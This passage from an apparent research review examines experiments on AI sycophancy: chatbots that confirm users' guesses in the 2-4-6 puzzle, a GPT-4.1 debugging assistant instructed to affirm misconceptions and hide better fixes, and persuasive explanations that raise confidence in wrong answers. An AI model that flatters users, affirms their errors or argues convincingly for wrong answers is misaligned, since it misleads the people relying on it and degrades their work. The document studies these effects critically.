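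On these figures, most of the default group's overconfidence came before the chatbot had shown anyone a new triple, and the conversation added only about 5 points. The default chatbot's larger effect was to leave that early overconfidence in place, whereas seeing two random triples removed most of it. This roughly matches the older research on advice, which suggested that affirmation does harm mainly by leaving people uncorrected.

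Random triples worked better than triples chosen to prove people wrong. A disconfirming triple only had to contradict the guess the person had just stated. To someone who guessed "increases by 2", the chatbot might show 2-8-14, which refutes that guess but still goes up in equal steps. The person could move on to "even numbers that go up by the same amount" and still be wrong, with one triple left to see. The random triple 40-6-88 rules out equal steps, consecutive numbers and increasing order at once.

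Even so, about 70% of the random group failed to find the rule. The mathematical user starts with every possible rule and only has to weigh them, whereas real people also have to think of the correct one, "any three even numbers". Good evidence can show them that their guess is wrong without suggesting a better one. The grading was also strict. "Any three numbers" counted as wrong because it was too general, even though it fit everything the participants saw.

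### How far the results support the conclusion

The results on confidence are much firmer than those on discovery. The change in confidence differed between the confirming and disconfirming groups by about 30 points, or roughly one standard deviation, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rule was discovered by 8.4% of the confirming group and 14.1% of the disconfirming group, which is not a significant difference (p = .143). The researchers had preregistered a prediction about this comparison, which is the most direct test of whether confirming examples prevent discovery.

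The default group found the rule less often than the disconfirming group (about 6 people against 14). The difference was only just significant (p = .043), and on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. By far the strongest result on discovery is the 23.6-point gap between the default and random groups (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0 points). This comparison was exploratory, meaning it was not one of the study's main predictions, but a gap this large is hard to explain by a lucky choice of comparison.

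Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot behaved "indistinguishably" from the one instructed to confirm, because the two groups' results did not differ significantly and passed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. But the test counted differences of up to 11.3 points in confidence as small enough, and the default group's confidence rose by only 5.4 points in total. For discovery, the limit was 11.9 points, which is larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming groups that the researchers treat as a real effect. The two chatbots may well have had similar effects, but the experiment was too small to show this with any precision.

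More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Perhaps the random triples frustrated people, and those who left were doing worst. This could have exaggerated the random group's success, but not by enough to explain it. If everyone who left the random group had failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule. And if those who gave no final rating had not changed their confidence, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

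The researchers disclose several departures from their registered plan. They had planned to exclude incomplete cases but instead used a language model to recover partial answers, to reduce the differences in dropout. They changed the statistical test for discovery to one better suited to low rates. They also graded the guesses with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, because it was cheaper and available through their university. None of these changes looks like an attempt to get a more favorable result. The change of grader could still affect the closer comparisons, because grading a few borderline answers differently, such as "even numbers, going up", could shift a difference of eight people.

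A more basic limit is that no group worked without a chatbot, and no group saw only 2-4-6. So when Batista and Griffiths write that the default chatbot "suppressed" discovery, they can only mean that people found the rule less often with it than with better examples. The paper doesn't report how many participants had the right rule in round 1, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot led anyone away from a correct answer. It also doesn't test the model's prediction that the share of people who are right should stay the same.

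### Was the default chatbot sycophantic?

The evidence that the default chatbot chose confirming examples comes from the participants' results. The paper does not report how often the chatbot's triples fitted the participant's guess, or whether people with different guesses saw different triples. A chatbot asked for a set of even numbers might instead show 8-10-12 to everyone, regardless of their guess, because tidy sequences are common in its training text. Those triples would mislead most people just as badly, but they would not count as sycophancy, because the chatbot would not be responding to the user's belief. Comparing the triples shown to people with different guesses would show whether the chatbot was adapting its examples to those guesses.

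Language models favour confirming examples even when there is no user to please. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues had eleven models play a version of Wason's game, proposing triples and guessing the hidden rule for up to 45 turns. With ordinary instructions, all eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tried about one guess-breaking triple for every four that fitted and found the rule in 11% of games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about two for every three and found it in 73%. Models that tried more guess-breaking triples tended to succeed more often, as Wason's students had.

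The comparison is loose, because these models were solving the puzzle, whereas the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' experiment was running it for someone else. Still, it makes it plausible that a chatbot illustrates whichever hypothesis is under discussion, no matter who proposed it. Yao and colleagues' finding that models lean towards a claim in the question before any training on human ratings suggests the same. Batista and Griffiths leave the cause open. They list training on ratings as one possibility, along with tendencies to read a stated guess as a request to verify it and to continue a conversation consistently. A developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem, but a user who sees only examples that fit their guess is misled whatever the cause.

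### Praise without selected examples

The agreeable chatbot had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent and correct, but none about which triples to show. Its group found the rule twice as often as the default group, 11.8% against 5.9%, so there is no sign that praise alone kept people from finding it. The difference is only about 12 people against 6, though, and could easily be due to chance. The effect of praise on confidence is also unclear. The group's average change in confidence was no higher than the confirming group's 9.5 points, the largest in the experiment. If the chatbot praised people's first guesses before they rated their confidence, their starting confidence would already have included some of the effect.

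The experiment gives no sign that praise made people worse at the puzzle, and it suggests that the choice of examples matters more. But it can't properly separate the two effects, because the agreeable chatbot also chose its own triples. It was told to make people feel correct, so it may have chosen triples that fitted their guesses, and we can't tell without a count of the triples. A cleaner design would show everyone the same random triples but praise only half the participants. If the praised half still lost confidence when 40-6-88 appeared, flattery would look fairly harmless as long as good evidence came with it, whereas praise itself would be a danger if they held on to their guesses.

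### Outside the puzzle

So far the finding appears to rest on this one experiment, which was very different from most conversations with a chatbot. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on it for $1.10, and had no reason to care whether the rule was "even numbers" or "goes up in twos". Batista and Griffiths point out that the effect could be smaller for political and social beliefs, because people hold them more firmly, or larger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects. They add that matching the user's ideas is often the right thing to do in creative work.

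The experiment also did not measure whether confidence affects when people stop testing, because everyone played three rounds. Wason's students could choose when to stop, and the ones who were wrong stopped after fewer than half as many triples as the ones who were right. If a chatbot's examples have the same effect on someone who is free to end the conversation, the extra confidence would harm them more than it harmed these participants.

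On the other hand, real users can ask their own questions. Nobody in the experiment could ask whether 1-3-5 fitted the rule, and the answer would have refuted "goes up in twos" immediately. But people might not think to ask, and telling them to might not be enough. In some early experiments, people readily followed instructions to look for disconfirming triples but did not find the rule any more efficiently. But *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* reports that people given such instructions solved the puzzle significantly more often than people told to confirm their guesses or given no strategy.

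A change in wording can help people find the rule. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter called every triple either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying that it did or did not fit. DAX triples were the ones that went up, and MED triples were all the rest. People tried even fewer triples that they expected to fall outside the DAX rule, yet they solved the puzzle much more often. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and looked for examples of it too, so their usual habit of testing for a "yes" led them to the cases they had been missing.

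## Debugging with an assistant that accepts the user's mistakes

The participants in the number puzzle could not ask the chatbot their own questions, and nothing depended on their answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates did something closer to ordinary work. They tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their mistakes and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Because researchers can score a repaired program, the experiment shows whether agreement led to worse work as well as how it affected people's beliefs.

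### The task

One program in the study trained a machine-learning model to predict whether someone has a high or low income from facts such as their occupation and marital status. The data covers people whose income level is already known. The model learns from one part of the data, the training set, and the programmer then tests it on people outside that set.

The researchers planted four errors in this program:

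- The data contained about ten low earners for every high earner. A model that labels everyone a low earner is right 91% of the time but never finds a high earner.
- Nothing limited the model's complexity, so it *overfitted*, which means it memorised details of the training examples that do not hold for other people.
- The program did not shuffle the data before splitting it, so the people in the test differed from those in the training set.
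- It did not convert categories such as occupation into a suitable numerical form.

Each error had a short fix, often a single setting. The second program predicted wine quality and had four errors of its own. The most serious was that the sulfur dioxide values were about a million times larger than the acidity values.

Participants could see how well their model performed. In one readout, the income model classified 97% of the people in the training set correctly. In the test, it found only 9% of the high earners, and only 22% of the people it labelled high earners were correctly labelled. Participants aimed to raise the F1 score, which combines these two rates into a number between 0 and 1. Here it was 2 × 0.22 × 0.09 / (0.22 + 0.09), or about 0.13.

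### One misconception and two replies

One participant decided that the income model could not be overfitting because the data had only six features, meaning six facts about each person. But the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a tree with no depth limit can overfit even with six features by dividing people into smaller and smaller groups until it fits individuals. The participant's reasoning sounds plausible because a model with few inputs seems to have little to memorise.

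This participant used the low-sycophancy chatbot, which corrected the idea directly and suggested code to fix the overfitting. The high-sycophancy chatbot was instructed to start by affirming whatever the user believed, offer solutions that fit that belief, and never hint at better ones. Someone with the same idea who used that chatbot would probably have tried to fix something other than the overfitting.

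Another participant asked the high-sycophancy chatbot a question about the wine program that rested on a misconception. The chatbot confirmed the misconception and supplied irrelevant code. The participant took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several turns trying and failing to make the code run. They said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

The correction in the first case did not work either, apparently because the participant did not believe it. The participant ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had said that overfitting was the problem.

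### How the researchers built and checked the chatbots

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model compared the user's question with a list of the program's errors and wrote notes on what the user seemed to believe and misunderstand. The chatbot received these notes but not the list. The low-sycophancy version had no instructions for handling misconceptions, while the high-sycophancy version was told to affirm them and keep the user unaware of them.

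Bo and colleagues found that the notes alone made GPT-4.1 more corrective than usual, so the low-sycophancy chatbot corrected users more than a default assistant would. The notes gave both chatbots part of the answer, which the high-sycophancy chatbot withheld. The researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. Because the experiment had no group that used a default assistant or worked without a chatbot, it can't show how much of any difference came from harmful agreement and how much from unusually good correction.

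To check that the chatbots differed as intended, the researchers tested them on 160 questions, half of which contained a misconception. They based the questions with misconceptions on ones from pilot participants and wrote the rest partly with AI. GPT-4o compared each pair of replies without being told which chatbot wrote which. The table shows how often it picked each chatbot's reply, excluding ties.

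| Comparison | High-sycophancy chatbot | Low-sycophancy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| More validating, questions with a misconception | 90% | 9% |
| More accurate, questions with a misconception | 23% | 68% |
| More validating, open questions | 55% | 43% |
| More accurate, open questions | 45% | 53% |

The differences on open questions were not significant. The high- and low-sycophancy chatbots also scored similarly on multiple-choice computer science tests, with 82% and 80% at college level and 95% and 96% at high-school level. The instructions to agree do not seem to have made the chatbot less capable in general.

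The researchers had less success in matching tone. Sentiment-analysis software rated the two chatbots' replies significantly differently when the question contained a misconception. On a small sample of open questions, a human expert judged the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 63% of the time and the other 3% of the time. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of a warmer tone from that of a missing correction, though a warmer tone would not by itself put the wrong code in a reply.

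### Similar habits, worse repairs

Each participant used both chatbots, one for each program, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The researchers varied which chatbot came first and which program each was used for. Because this within-subjects design compares people with themselves, the result can't be due to a few unusually skilled students.

The researchers measured improvement on a scale where 0% is the F1 score of the faulty program and 100% is the score with all four errors fixed. Participants improved their models by 49% on average with the low-sycophancy chatbot and by 5% with the high-sycophancy one. Results varied widely, with spreads of 41 and 63 points respectively. If these are standard deviations, the difference between the averages is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large, but a sample of 24 people is too small to estimate it precisely. With a spread of 63 points around an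 average of 5, some people using the high-sycophancy chatbot almost certainly made their models worse.

To find out why, two of the researchers went through every session and classified the questions, replies and code changes. Participants' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots (p = .52), and participants relied on the chatbot's advice for a similar share of the work (p = .83). But the high-sycophancy chatbot confirmed their beliefs far more often (p < .0001). Participants using it spent significantly more of their time making incorrect changes on its advice, which the researchers classified as over-reliance (p = .0004), and less of their time following good advice (p = .004).

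These results don't show that agreement made people less critical, though the term "over-reliance" may suggest it. Participants followed both chatbots about equally often, but one chatbot gave worse advice whenever their questions started from a mistake. The result therefore comes partly from how the researchers built the chatbots. The classification also involved judgment, and the lead coder had designed the experiment and run the sessions. The two coders agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

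Affirming a user's mistaken idea can make their work worse even if it doesn't make them more confident, because they spend time on the wrong problem while the real error stays in the program. The harm should be greatest where the mistake decides whether the work succeeds. It may be small elsewhere, as in some writing tasks where agreement made no difference to the quality of the final text.

### Beliefs that did not change

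Before and after each session, participants rated 12 statements about the program, such as "A primary problem is that the dataset is unbalanced". Half the statements were true. Ratings ranged from −100 (confident the statement is false) to 100 (confident it is true), with 0 meaning unsure. The researchers flipped the sign of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, then averaged all the ratings to get what they call *confidence-weighted accuracy*.

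This score rose significantly with the low-sycophancy chatbot (p = .001; effect size 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1) but not with the high-sycophancy chatbot (p = .51). The paper reports an effect size of 0.63 for the high-sycophancy chatbot, but the test statistic printed next to it implies a value nearer 0.3.

A regression that adjusts for starting scores, knowledge, task and order estimates the effect of sycophancy at −21.6 points (standard error 6.7). This probably overstates the effect on the average participant, because the same regression adjusts the effect by +17.2 points for people who use AI heavily. If the model is coded in the usual way, sycophancy lowered light users' scores by 21.6 points and heavy users' scores by only about 4. Bo and colleagues suggest that frequent use may help people cope with sycophancy. But the adjustment for heavy use has a standard error of 8.5 points,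 so the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots (p = .62), but the chatbots had different effects on how strongly people held their beliefs. Neither significantly changed confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The low-sycophancy chatbot improved beliefs that had been wrong (p = .028, effect size 0.82), while the high-sycophancy chatbot did not (p = .77).

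The researchers conclude that sycophancy "can reinforce misconceptions", but they did not find that people became significantly more confident in wrong beliefs. The misconceptions survived because nothing corrected them. Similarly, in the number puzzle, the default chatbot mostly left people's early overconfidence in place.

The paper also says that the low-sycophancy chatbot made people better calibrated, but confidence-weighted accuracy does not measure calibration. Suppose someone is right about 9 of the 12 statements and rates their confidence at 50 each time. If 0 means a 50% chance of being right and 100 means certainty, a rating of 50 means 75%, so they are perfectly calibrated. Their score is (9 × 50 − 3 × 50) / 12 = 25. If they instead rate their confidence at 100 each time, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points, yet their score doubles to 50. The researchers calculated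 a Brier score for a short knowledge quiz at the start, and could have done the same with these ratings to show whether confidence matched accuracy.

The experiment found differences between the two chatbots in corrections, reliance and performance, but participants' ratings of the statement "The chatbot made me more confident in my ideas" did not differ significantly. The experiment does not establish whether the agreeable chatbot made anyone more overconfident than before.

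### Seven of 24 noticed

In interviews afterwards, half the participants said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five described differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as in the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven (29%) described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot continually reinforcing their ideas. Participants had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and nobody had told them that the two behaved differently.

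Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly either. But participants felt that the low-sycophancy chatbot had helped them consider more alternatives (p = .02) and that their model had improved more with it (p = .04). They could tell to some extent that one session had gone better, but often attributed the difference to themselves. One participant thought they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open questions.

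That second explanation is partly right. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved alike when users made requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because these requests revealed little about what the user believed. The researchers therefore encouraged participants to begin with their own hypotheses. An open question gives the assistant no theory to agree with, so people who usually ask such questions should lose less than these participants did. This doesn't settle whether noticing the flattery would also have protected them.

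### Assistants without instructions to agree

Default assistants also seem to repeat users' mistakes back to them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items in survival scenarios, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to agree, and did not give it the experts' rankings. For each additional wrong item in the top six of a person's first list, the assistant's top six contained 0.26 more wrong items on average.

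The final rankings were also worse when the assistant repeated more of the person's errors. Accuracy was about 0.09 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it repeated all of them than when it repeated none. This is only a correlation. People who were especially attached to a wrong item may have argued for it, persuaded the assistant to include it and then kept it in their final list anyway.

*The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) reports a test of five language models that helped simulated students check their work. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 15 when the student mentioned the right one. The same assistant may therefore give better help to people who already know the answer.

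### Would experts do better?

The students in the debugging experiment were all novices, who averaged about three correct answers out of five on the opening quiz. No study seems to have directly compared experts and novices using the same sycophantic chatbot. Experts should have fewer mistaken ideas for it to accept and are better able to recognise bad advice. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) goes further and argues that a deferential AI helps experts, whose feedback steers it towards better work, while novices steer it towards their own errors. This argument is a conceptual framework, not an experimental result.

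The closest evidence comes from studies of AI assistance in general. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a small experiment in which programmers looked for bugs with or without GPT-4o mini, using software that can prove whether a fix is correct. On most measures, those without the AI did as well or better. However, the AI helped complete novices with simple bugs, and experts in the programming language could use it to reach the solution faster. Some of its suggestions looked reasonable but led programmers in a fruitless direction. Perhaps the people most vulnerable to an agreeable assistant are those who, like the students with the income model, know enough to form a theory but too little to test it.

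Professional habits do not remove the problem entirely. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) identified belief confirmation, the tendency to favour what fits one's preconceptions, in 77 actions that eight developers took involving a language model. The developers later reversed 26 of these actions. The bias could also lead developers to reject correct answers. After ChatGPT gave one developer a faulty answer, he assumed its later, correct answer was wrong too. Experts may have fewer misconceptions than students, but correcting the ones they have could be just as hard.

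## Answers with reasons attached: explanations that persuade without informing

In the debugging experiment, the user supplied a theory and the chatbot accepted it. An assistant can also propose an answer and argue for it. Once the user adopts that answer, the argument supports their own view and may make them more confident without helping them judge whether the answer is right.

### First the answer, then the explanation

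Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students puzzles that involved picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then could revise both after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. In one half of the experiment, the explanation was a few lines of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other half, it was a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced a specialised puzzle-solving model. The students earned money for each correct answer.

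| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. This increase in confidence was statistically significant (p = .010) but small, at 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Ratings on that scale can't be compared directly with accuracy percentages, so these figures don't show how overconfident anyone was. The explanation also always came last, so participants may have become surer partly because they were considering the same puzzle for the third time.

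The researchers also analyzed the 206 puzzles on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. From the reported percentages, the AI must have been right on 108 of these and wrong on 98. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose from zero to 64.8% after they saw its answer, then fell to 62.0% after they saw its explanation. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. Explanations showed no sign of helping people accept correct answers or reject wrong ones, although a sample of 27 could easily miss a moderate effect.

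The overall accuracy figures are so close to the averages for these 206 puzzles that they probably describe the same ones. If so, the net gain from seeing the AI's answer includes a large loss. Participants would have started with about 76 correct answers, all on puzzles where the AI was wrong, and had only 33 correct on those puzzles after seeing its answer. They would have gained 70 correct answers on puzzles where the AI was right, for a net gain of 27. The explanations did not recover any of the 43 correct answers lost.

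The researchers told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, a rough average of the two models' test results. But it was right on only 52% of the puzzles where it disagreed with the participant. An AI is often less accurate when it disagrees with someone, because people with some skill at a task tend to agree with a good AI on the easier cases. Its overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how far someone should trust it over their own answer.

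Participants who were more confident at first were less willing to switch. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their initial confidence was 1, and 36% when it was 5. Cohen and colleagues did not split the later rise in confidence by whether the AI was right, so the rise may have come mostly from correct answers. They also did not report separate results for cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, which matter most when a doctor asks an AI to confirm a diagnosis.

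### Eight forms of advice

The effect of advice might depend on how an AI presents it. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims as true or false and say whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Participants could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and revise their judgment. The researchers prepared eight forms of the advice by hand, using evidence from Wikipedia.

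| Form | What the advice did | Did accuracy rise reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Stated the key evidence plainly | Yes |
| Scaffold Explanation | Reasoned step by step from the evidence | Yes |
| Triggering Distrust | Mixed the evidence with absurdities | Yes |
| Information Distortion | Removed or altered the key detail | Yes |
| Intentional Misleading | Tried to confuse the reader | Yes |
| Alternative Framing | Added distracting detail | No (p = .088) |
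| Interpretive Alternative | Raised competing readings | No (p = .064) |
| Socratic Questioning | Asked about missing information | No (p = .57) |

Confidence rose under all eight forms, including the three that brought no reliable gain in accuracy. The clearest case is Socratic Questioning. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, people were asked how ASICS and Nike were connected. Such questions left people more confident but not more accurate. Heath and Gonzalez's rationale construction could explain this, since a question also prompts people to go over their case again.

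Across all eight forms, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, so much of the added confidence may have been warranted. Sabouri and colleagues did not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which would have shown whether it was. People liked Alternative Framing best, although it did not reliably improve accuracy.

The ranking of the forms is less trustworthy than the general rise in confidence. Each form came with its own five claims, so a form that seemed better may just have had easier claims. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Scaffold Explanation or Oracle produced the largest gain. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so any advice that made people more suspicious would have improved their scores. This could be why absurd and misleading advice did so well.

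### Convincingly wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown the risk from a bad explanation. It drew on the same collection of claims, which people had written to fool others, but used equal numbers of true and false ones. Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

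| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people were about as accurate with explanations as with passages (74% against 73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help at all.

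The confidence results follow a different pattern. People who had help were fairly confident even in their wrong judgments, but those who read explanations were less confident than those who read the passages. The study is therefore good evidence that wrong explanations mislead people, but not that explanations make people more confident than other kinds of help do.

Seeing arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but also made them doubt its correct verdicts. On these figures, if an AI were right 60% of the time, people would be about 66% accurate with either version. The two-sided version would give higher accuracy only with a less accurate AI, and a single explanation would work better with a more accurate one, unless that AI's errors were harder to spot than GPT-3.5's.

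Later experiments have mostly confirmed that explanations make people follow an AI more, but the effects on accuracy have been mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict things such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

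In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics questions that they were unlikely to be able to work out themselves. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. With a supporting explanation, they accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 68% and 47%.

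The researchers call supporting explanations "persuasive but not informative", which overstates their results. Acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. However, these differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

### Why a fluent reason proves little

In the puzzle experiment, the AI explained every answer, right or wrong, so the presence of an explanation was no evidence that the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). The AI's answer was useful evidence because the AI was right more often than the participants. Any further evidence had to come from the explanation's content.

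An explanation can look almost the same whether the answer is true or false. Si and colleagues' experiment included the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT wrote that he "ranks third all-time" when asked to support the claim, and that he ranks fifth when asked to refute it. Both replies cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins. A reader who doesn't know baseball can't tell from the prose which rank is wrong.

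Reasons can influence people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read an AI's reasons for or against an answer. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, supporting reasons that people wrote themselves barely affected their confidence, but an AI's reasons are more likely to be new to the reader.

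People can sometimes tell from an explanation itself that it is wrong. For example, ChatGPT rejected as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. When participants correctly overruled an explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself.

Better models may make fewer slips that reveal a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's written reasoning helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Training on preferences seemed to make this worse in one small model. When raters had misjudged a wrong arithmetic answer without the reasoning, reading the reasoning exposed the error 72% of the time before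 preference training and 60% after. The raters were AI models that agreed only moderately with people, so the effect on human readers could be different.

### Explanations people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. Checking the explanation should take much less effort than solving the problem, and a wrong answer should usually fail the check.

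Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A valid route proves the AI's answer right, but if the route is bad, the maze may still have another way through. In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Fok and Weld cite, people who saw the AI's route did better than either people or the AI alone.

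Many explanations, however, show only how the AI reached its answer. For example, an AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake may highlight the words that most influenced its answer, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier studies. In all five with checkable explanations, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this gain, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores produced it without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, and they were reviewing results already published.

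People also need evidence they can check explanations against. In a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants had the evidence documents at hand. Explanations did not increase their reliance on wrong answers, and they often used the documents to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. But having the evidence doesn't always protect people. In Si and colleagues' experiment, those who saw both the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages.

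The strongest evidence in favor of explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, above the 60% they would have got by always following it. The students who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%).

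These explanations were probably easier to check than those for the visual puzzles, because participants could compare them with the text of the question. They may also have been less one-sided, because the researchers had asked the AI to comment on every answer option, which could have given participants grounds for rejecting its choice. The experiments also used different models, so they can't show which of these differences mattered. Explanations adapted from a test-preparation guide raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so having the text of the question was clearly not enough for participants. Even with the AI's explanations, they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

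## Medical diagnosis: when the system confirms a first reading

Pathologists often ask a colleague to look at the same tissue sample, because judgments made by eye vary from person to person. Software that analyses medical images can act as this second reader. Unlike a chatbot, it usually receives only the image, not the doctor's opinion, so a matching reading can't be flattery, but it can still make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

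### When a matching reading is good evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), Maron, Utikal and colleagues had 12 dermatologists each classify 100 skin images as melanoma or harmless mole. Biopsies had already established the right answers. The dermatologists first worked alone. Later they saw the same images again with their own first answers, an AI classifier's result and its confidence score.

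| First answer | Classifier | Share of images | Dermatologists changed their answer | Dermatologists' confidence | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55% | 0% | 67.9% → 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% | 1% | 62.3% → 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 27% | 46% | 60.8% → 46.0% | 65.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 39% | 63.2% → 47.9% | 32.9% |

The dermatologists and the classifier agreed on 63 of every 100 images, and they were right about 55 of those. A dermatologist's first answer was right 65% of the time overall, but 87% when the classifier matched it. On the images where they agreed, the dermatologists' average confidence rose from 67.0% to 79.1%. They rated their confidence on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", so these percentages aren't strictly probabilities. If we treat them as probabilities, the dermatologists may have had reason to be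 even more confident when the classifier agreed.

Agreement was this informative because the two mostly made different mistakes. The dermatologists were wrong on 35% of images and the classifier on 18%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6%. The actual figure was 8%, and the difference could be due to chance. If the classifier had made all its mistakes on images the dermatologists also got wrong, it would have been just as accurate, but the two would have agreed on 83 of every 100 images and been right on about 65 of those 83, or 78%. A doctor therefore can't judge how informative a classifier's agreement is from its accuracy alone.

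A doctor and the software may make the same mistake because an image would mislead almost anyone, or because the software learned from diagnoses by doctors with the same habits. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct when one reading influenced the other. This can happen when a doctor names the suspected disease before asking a chatbot for its opinion, or sees the software's reading before forming their own.

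When the dermatologists and the classifier were both wrong, the dermatologists almost never changed their answer, and their confidence rose by 7.5 points. The classifier's low score on these images was a sign that it might be wrong. The dermatologists may have partly taken this into account, because their confidence rose more, by 12.4 points, when both were right.

When the classifier disagreed with the dermatologists, their confidence fell from 61.7% to 44.3%, and they changed their answer in 43% of these cases. They were only slightly more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one, but their overall accuracy still rose from 65.0% to 73.6% because the classifier was right in most disagreements. The classifier alone reached 81.9%. The dermatologists' average confidence across all images rose only from 65.0% to 66.8%, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The study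 had only 12 dermatologists, all of whom were also its coauthors.

### Radiology residents and mammograms

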